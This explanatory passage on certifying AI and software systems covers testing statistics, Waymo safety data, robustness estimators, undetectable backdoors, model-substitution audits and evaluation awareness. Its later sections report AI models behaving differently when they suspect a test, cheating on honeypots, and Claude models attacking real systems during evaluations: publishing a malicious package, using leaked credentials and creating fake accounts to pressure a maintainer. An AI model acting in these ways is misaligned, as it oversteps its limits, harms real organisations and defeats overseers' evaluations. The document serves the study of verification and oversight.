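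Verification is harder for language, as the sentence classifier in the table shows. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires an honest answer. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated several rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 such questions in 2026. But a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, not the far larger language model that produces the numbers.

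A chatbot's answers also lack a precisely defined forbidden region. "Harmful advice" is not a set of inequalities, and even a list of forbidden texts would leave out countless rewordings. A developer could state narrower requirements precisely, for example that replacing one word with a synonym never changes a yes-or-no answer, but proving them would reveal little about whether the model obeys the rules people care about. The refund limit is precise, but the natural place to prove it is in the payment software, an ordinary program far smaller than the language model. For behaviour that depends on the model itself, developers have to rely mostly on testing, which can at best estimate how often the model fails.

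## What testing can establish

A company tests its refund agent on 3,000 complaints, picked at random from those it receives, and the agent never exceeds its $500 limit. It may still overpay on some other complaint, but if it overpaid often, it would probably have done so at least once in the test. From this result, the company can calculate a likely upper bound on how often the agent overpays.

### The rule of three

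Let p be the probability that a system fails on a random case. The probability of a clean run, meaning no failures in n independent cases, is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3, so a system with a failure rate of 3/n or more has at most about a 5% chance of a clean run. After a clean run, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For the refund agent, that limit is one complaint in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one overpayment in 10,000 complaints, the company would need 30,000 clean tests. One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

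The 95% is a property of the test, not of the agent. If a thousand companies each submitted an agent that overpays on exactly one complaint in 1,000, about 50 would pass.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as in real use. Testing the frozen braking network twice on the same image, for example, adds no evidence. It further assumes that every failure is noticed and that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. A system that can recognise a test might behave differently during one.

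### One failure in a billion hours

For their braking network, Levy and Perl use aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the network meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would each need about 340 years.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They estimated how long a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run in testing before its first failure. It would take over a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

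Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

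Backup computers do not solve the problem either. If three computers each fail independently on one flight in 1,000, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But three copies of a program share the same bugs. In experiments reviewed by Littlewood and Strigini, even programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two automatic-braking networks trained on similar photographs would probably miss some of the same pedestrians.

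Littlewood and Strigini model an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without a failure. Under their model, the observer should then give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

### What prior evidence adds

Most assessors already have some evidence about a system before they test it. A carmaker, for example, has inspected the design, tested the parts and run simulations before road testing begins. Bayesian methods use this earlier evidence to set a starting probability, then update it as test results come in. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a cautious version for self-driving cars, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the calculation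 then uses the least favourable starting probability consistent with them.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before the test that a system fails at no more than a tenth of the permitted rate, L. In the least favourable case, the true rate is exactly L/10 with probability 90% and just above L with probability 10%, so the odds that the system is acceptable are 9 to 1. A trial without a failure is slightly more likely if the rate is L/10, and n such trials in a row multiply the odds by about e^(0.9Ln). The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, when n is about 0.83/L, which is little more than a quarter of the 3/L trials that the rule of three requires. An assessor who starts at only 50% needs about 3.3/L trials, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the amount of testing required.

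By the same arithmetic, a target of one failure in a billion hours still requires 830 million hours of testing, or about 95,000 years. Prior evidence therefore makes testing useful for moderate targets. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* similarly concludes that the method supports feasible arguments about self-driving cars for certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher involved in this work said the realistic question is how much the driving adds to what the maker could already claim.

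For the most demanding targets, an observer needs nearly all the required confidence before testing begins, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anything could provide it. A good record in earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is about 92%.

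Computers have since become fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that this changes what is feasible. But they add that the software that runs the tests, or the software that judges the answers, may itself be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that a driving simulator gets glare so wrong that its results are worthless, no number of simulated drives can justify much more than 99% confidence in how the car handles glare. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a test can show depends on the system, the other evidence and the money available.

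### Miles without a driver

Driving is a good test case because crash statistics provide a benchmark. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, which is the figure the rule of three gives. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

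Showing that the cars are better than human drivers usually takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, we would expect about 43 deaths over five billion miles instead of 54, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Kalra and Paddock found that a test of that length has only a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement, and that raising the chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less driving. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car is no worse than human drivers on this measure.

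Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers on similar streets over the same distance. The last row of the table instead uses the 2013 national death rate.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
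| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | not reported separately |

Chance cannot explain the differences in the first two rows. A count of 183 might easily have come out 25 higher or lower, but not 800 higher. The rate of serious crashes is less certain because there were only three, but by the rule for small counts it is no more than about eight over this distance, still far below 58. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance.

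The benchmark is less certain than these intervals suggest. Waymo increases the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, still nearly four times Waymo's number. The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

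271 million miles are too few to establish much about deaths. Even with no deaths, they would give 94.8% confidence that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national rate, just short of the usual 95%. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes motorways and motorcycles while Waymo's analysis covers only city streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes, and counts them together with serious injuries.

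### Adding up cities and software versions

The totals combine five urban areas. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, so the overall figure of 82% depends on the mix of streets its taxis have driven on. It gives little information about places unlike any of the five. Waymo notes that its data includes little driving in snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

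A good total can also hide a poor or uncertain result in one city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, so a driver no better than they are would have none about 15% of the time.

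Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal in vehicle safety research and points out that splitting the data would leave too little to analyse. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's taxis have affected road safety so far, but a certificate usually concerns the version about to go on the road. If that version had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would show only that its rate is below 0.3 per million miles, while the human rate is 0.21. Using the older miles assumes that the new version is at least as safe as its predecessors. But as Littlewood and Strigini warned, a change that fixes one fault can introduce a worse one, and miles driven before the change cannot rule this out.

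Waymo approves new software based on evaluations it runs before release, and afterwards uses the crash record from these miles to check whether that process works. A carmaker that needs a certificate before its first car is on the road has no such record, so it has to find faster ways to estimate a failure rate.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Levy and Perl's scheme tries to do this for the braking network. An authority first sets the permitted failure rate and the range of disturbances. Two statistical tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and its extension gRoMA, then estimate the network's probability of failure.

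RoMA starts with an image that the network classifies correctly, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. It runs the network on many randomly disturbed copies and records, for each copy, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer, such as "road sign". The network fails when that score gets too high. RoMA doesn't need to observe a failure, because it fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. Before fitting the curve, it uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores are normally distributed. If they are not, it rescales them with the Box–Cox transformation and checks again.

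Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when the score exceeds 0.50. Failure is then six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in a billion would be that high. A thousand copies could thus support a claim of one failure in a billion, although none came close to failing.

Extrapolating from a bell curve requires far less testing, but the result depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. The highest of a thousand scores is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average. Suppose that one disturbed copy in 100,000 has glare exactly over the pedestrian, and the network misses the person completely. A sample of a thousand copies has a 99% chance of including no such case. The scores would then fit a bell curve, and RoMA would report one failure in a billion when the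 true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate from one image to a whole category. It draws a random set of pedestrian images, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. A pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect visibility therefore does not count as a failure. The certificate measures how reliably correct answers stay correct when the images are disturbed, so ordinary accuracy needs a separate test.

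In the braking case study, the authority divides the permitted risk among three disturbances and weights each by how often it occurs. Levy and Perl give no numbers for this step, so the ones here are invented. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Suppose glare is present 1% of the time and a scratched lens 0.1%. The authority could then allow failure rates of 0.3 in a billion under noise, 50 in a billion under glare and 200 in a billion with a scratched lens. After weighting, these contribute 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in a billion, which add up to the limit of one in a billion. If glare were present 2% of the time instead, the total would rise to 1.5 in a billion, and the car would exceed the limit even though the network had not changed.

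The best evidence for RoMA comes from small networks on which researchers could compute the exact answer. An algorithm called Exact Count does this by dividing the input region into smaller and smaller pieces and adding up those in which the network fails. This takes hours on the 300-neuron aircraft networks. Levy and Perl report that RoMA took under 16 minutes on the same networks and that its estimates were within 1% of the exact ones.

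RoMA's estimates have also been close when its main assumption failed. When researchers tested language models on sentences with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. In two cases where they could check every possible error, RoMA estimated that the model's answer survived 94.44% and 93.94% of them, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for certifying a failure rate of one in a billion, because the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times that rate.

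Levy and Perl accept that RoMA gives no formal guarantee when the scores do not follow a bell curve. They suggest either checking every input, which is rarely practical, or choosing a narrower or different set of disturbances for which the scores do follow one. For a language model, the second option might mean replacing words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, which users will still make.

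### How many samples the margin needs

The margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 99% confidence, we set this bound to 1%, which gives t = √(ln 100 / (2n)). The upper bound on the failure rate is the measured average plus t.

Even if every measured failure rate is zero, the margin t must not exceed the permitted rate. For a permitted rate of one in a billion, n must therefore be at least ln 100 / (2 × 10^−18), or about 2.3 billion billion. Each measurement needs a separate image and its own RoMA run. At a million images a second, the measurements would take about 73,000 years.

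Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it assumes only that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, so it must allow for measurements that vary as widely as possible. Results vary much less when failures are rare. If each trial is either a pass or a failure, the clean-run calculation needs far fewer trials for the same 99% confidence.

| Permitted failure rate | Clean trials needed | Samples needed under Hoeffding |
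|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Levy and Perl recognise that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative and could reject networks that are safe enough. They say the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. For their own target, the required sample is too large for the method to be usable.

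A certifier could instead disturb one random image per trial and count failures, without assuming a bell curve. At 1,000 images a second, 4.6 billion trials take 53 days. But each trial needs an independent scene. If the certifier generates the images from 10,000 photographs, the test covers many kinds of noise but only 10,000 street scenes. The result would also be a failure rate per image, not per hour. A car that makes 20 braking decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour, so if any wrong decision counts as a failure, one failure in a billion hours means one wrong decision in 72 trillion.

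### What queries leave unsettled

A test like this can only support a claim about a rate, however large the sample. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certificates covering every possible input face a more general limit: no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable here means that checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

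A verification method can have any two of three properties: soundness, completeness and tractability. Searching a network's on/off patterns is sound and complete, bound propagation is sound and tractable, and approving everything is complete and tractable.

Agarwal presents two theorems: a sound and complete checker cannot be tractable, and a sound and tractable checker cannot be complete. They are logically equivalent, since each means that no checker has all three properties, but Agarwal proves them differently. The first proof relies on Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness of network verification. For ordinary ReLU networks and requirements written as linear inequalities, it holds if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as nearly all computer scientists believe.

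The second proof is about queries, which are inputs the checker sends to the system to see its outputs. A fast checker can send only finitely many. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It complies if θ is at most some limit, such as 0.05.

Suppose a checker sends n queries, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most n + 1 gaps. At least one gap must be at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the limit is in the middle of that gap, all systems with thresholds in the gap give the same answers to the n queries, but only those with thresholds below the limit comply. A sound checker must therefore reject them all, including compliant systems whose thresholds cover a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, with nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a limit of 0.05, the checker cannot certify any compliant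 system.

This bound depends on choosing the limit after the queries, but in practice the certifier knows the limit before testing. If the limit is 0.05, the obvious query is 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 answers 1 and one with a threshold of 0.06 answers 0, so a single query separates Agarwal's two example systems. The query fails to identify a compliant system only if its threshold is exactly 0.05.

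The bound also assumes that the checker fixes all its queries in advance. A checker that chooses each query based on the last answer can halve the range where the threshold could lie each time. With nine queries, it can locate the threshold to within 0.002, while Agarwal's bound implies that a range of at least 0.05 must remain unsettled.

Most importantly, the proof assumes that the checker can only send queries. In the example, θ is a number stored in the system. A checker that can read it only has to compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and practically instant. Reading two numbers is enough to tell the two example systems apart, although Agarwal claims that even a checker with unlimited computing power could not do so without a query between 0.04 and 0.06. The same is true of less trivial systems. The four calculations for the two-unit braking network settled the result for every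 position of the pedestrian without any queries.

Agarwal also ran an experiment with a small trained network that should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Bound propagation certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. This shows that the bounds become loose over large regions, a limitation unrelated to the number of queries because the method examines the network's weights. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may violate the requirement somewhere, in which case no sound checker should certify the whole region.

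The query argument does apply to an outside auditor who can prompt a company's model but cannot inspect it. Suppose the refund agent pays any sum a customer asks for if the complaint contains a certain 20-character code. There are more than 10^31 possible codes of letters and digits, so a random test will practically never include the right one. After 3,000 clean trials, the auditor can still say correctly that fewer than one ordinary complaint in 1,000 leads to an overpayment. But a customer who knows the code can cause an overpayment every time. If the code is in an ordinary program, an auditor with access could find it by reading the program. If it is hidden in the weights of a large language model, access may not be enough, because nobody can yet read those weights the way they can read a program.

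## Systems that behave differently when they are checked

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software could detect the test. Laboratories test cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in a September 2015 notice to Volkswagen that the engine software tracked the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn on rollers. When these readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

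Every test relies on the assumption that behaviour under test represents behaviour in use, and repeating the test does not check that assumption. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs would have shown with 95% confidence that a Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit on fewer than one run in 1,000, but this result would have applied only to tests on laboratory rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on roads, where a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval procedure.

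### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed copies of Volkswagen's software and found the code that detected tests. A neural network has no comparable lines of code to find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's maker can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will reveal.

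The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly changing the input. Someone with the key to a backdoored braking network could imperceptibly alter almost any image of a pedestrian so that the network no longer recognised the person. The network would be about as accurate on ordinary images as one without a backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) procedure can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

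How much the theorem covers depends on what the checker may see.

| What the checker sees | Models covered | Assumption | What the checker cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outputs, for inputs of its choice | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with a random first layer, where training adjusts only the last layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

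Nobody has proved the stronger result, which covers a checker that can read the weights, for deep networks trained in the usual way. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended it to deep networks that the maker has scrambled with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, but a certifier could refuse them. The theorem also doesn't show that any existing product has a backdoor. An exact verifier with unlimited time could still find a backdoor, because it searches every input.

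The stronger result does limit verifiers that certify robustness, meaning that small changes to an input never change the answer. A backdoored network is not robust, so a sound verifier never certifies it. Where the theorem applies, a verifier that is both sound and fast must also reject nearly all honest networks, including robust ones. Otherwise, its verdicts would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

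Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show how to do this using the structure of the correct answers. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by three, but its maker has planted a wrong answer for 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model about 19 (7 + 12) and 12. Subtracting the second answer from the first, 57 − 36, gives the correct answer, 21, without sending the model a 7. Repeating this with other random numbers protects against occasional errors.

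The defence needs only the model's outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other well-structured functions, but the user has to know that the answers have this structure. No comparable formula is known for recognising pedestrians, since nobody can use the answers for two random photographs to work out whether another photograph shows a person. Further training is not a reliable remedy either, because the 2022 paper shows that some backdoors can survive it.

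### A certificate for one model and service from another

A company could also have a compliant model certified and then run a cheaper one. Customers usually reach a language model through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, so they cannot see which model produced the answer.

An auditor who has a copy of the certified model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the deployed system, then compare the answers. Language models choose words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers of 11 services differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save memory or changed a setting, so a difference does not prove fraud, but even an innocent change may matter for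 a certificate.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods of detecting model substitution against providers that make it harder to notice. Methods that use only the text struggled when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model, or when the provider used it for only some requests. If one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, the difference in average scores shrinks tenfold, so the auditor needs about a hundred times as many samples to detect it. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reveal much more than the text, but many providers do not release them.

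A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can send those to the certified model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test whose prompts resemble ordinary traffic. But the test requires a genuine copy of the certified model for comparison, which an outside auditor of a proprietary model rarely has.

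Crude substitution is easier to catch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers claiming to offer access to well-known commercial models. In nearly half of its identification tests, the result did not match the model the reseller named.

Attestation can identify which model is running without relying on the model's answers. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program and data they loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for Llama 3.1 that runs the audit inside the protected area. The processor signs the results together with a fingerprint of the model, and users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. The auditor does not have to show the developer its test questions, and the developer does not have to show the auditor the model's weights.

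The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Those keys would let an attacker forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is much less of an obstacle for the provider under audit than for an outsider, because the provider usually owns the machine or rents it from a business partner.

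A cryptographic proof can show, without any trust in the hardware, that a particular model produced a particular answer, but it takes far more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is practical for occasional spot checks, but not for every customer complaint.

Attestation establishes which model is running, but that model may still behave differently when it is tested. Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the test cars and customers' cars ran the same software.

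### Models that suspect a test

A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI evaluations and an artificial scenario may resemble one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on its tests of recent models before release in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

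The figure is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, or behaved differently as a result. Counts based on what a model writes can also be too low, since Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being evaluated.

In Anthropic's own tests, too, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. The company says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). One difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. If a model considers in 96 out of 100 runs that it might be in a test, only four runs remain to show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this.

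### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Anthropic has a measure that is more closely tied to behaviour. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the measure gives little information about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. The objection seems right, because a model that suspects a test could reach 6 either by choosing more cautious wording or by refraining from sabotage.

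Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

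This is direct evidence that a model can behave better because it believes it is being tested, but it comes from one honeypot and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, a third of the rate of the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. So a certifier who used only honeypots might overestimate its honesty.

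In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. When six models faced warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, all six made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted the success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

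These results conflict less than they seem to. peralice's added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it disclosed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. Models may respond mostly to what the tester appears to want. If so, the rate of suspicion alone would not show whether a test is representative or worthless.

There is less evidence of models deliberately hiding abilities. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an earlier AISI report. The report found that some models can underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously.

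### Real attacks in supposed simulations

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each evaluation, the testers asked Claude to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

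In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most installed Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model at first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real one.

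When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it accepted the Claude models' explanation that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment withdraws that conclusion because the only evidence for it was what the models had written.

To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown single outputs from the incident without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased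 towards whatever let it finish the task. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of the attack than it first seemed to.

A separate incident in AISI's own tests supports this reading. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results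 in other developers' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

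XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice the test. Anthropic suggests that better training explains much of the improvement, and found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise. Better training should also make the models safer on the real internet, whereas a model that behaves well because it notices a test may behave worse there. Tests in a replica cannot easily distinguish these explanations, and Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent real use as an open research problem.

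## Admitting only systems that can be proved or supervised

A company that cannot predict what its refund agent will do can still choose which of the agent's programs to run. It doesn't need to determine whether every possible program is harmless, because it can reject an unusual one without finding out. It only has to run the programs that pay ordinary refunds and reject any that overpay.

### The admission theorem

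Pérez-Acle works out when this is possible. Let P be the set of permitted programs, meaning those that obey the requirement. Let O be the obligatory programs, which the office must admit to do its work, and let A be the programs its checker actually admits. The checker does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that it admits every obligatory program and no forbidden one. It may admit or refuse the programs that are permitted but not obligatory.

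A checker that always finishes can do this exactly when some decidable set fits between O and P. If the checker may never give an answer for some programs, a confirmable set is enough. The proof is that the programs a working checker admits form such a set and, conversely, if such a set exists, the procedure that decides or confirms membership in it can serve as the checker.

If the office has to admit every compliant program, O equals P, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider covered this case in 2006, when they showed that analysing programs in advance can enforce the decidable policies and no others. Making infinitely many programs optional may not help. Suppose the office must run every compliant program written for a premium customer, but may refuse any program written for someone else. Judging the premium customers' programs is then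 as hard as the original problem.

### Programs built from approved calls

The refund office can keep its obligations small. Suppose the company supplies a payment function that pays the requested amount or $500, whichever is lower. The checker admits a program only if this function is its sole way of moving money and the program cannot load or generate further code. The checker can verify both conditions by reading the program's text, so A is decidable. Every payment by an admitted program is at most $500, so A lies within P. The office's ordinary work is looking up an order, calculating the refund and paying it. If the company has the agent write the programs for this work with the capped function, O lies within A.

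The checker rejects the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture and then pays $600, because it calls the bank directly. If the program is rewritten to use the capped function, the checker accepts it. It will then pay $500 if the conjecture is false and nothing if it is true, and the office doesn't need to know whether the conjecture is true to admit it.

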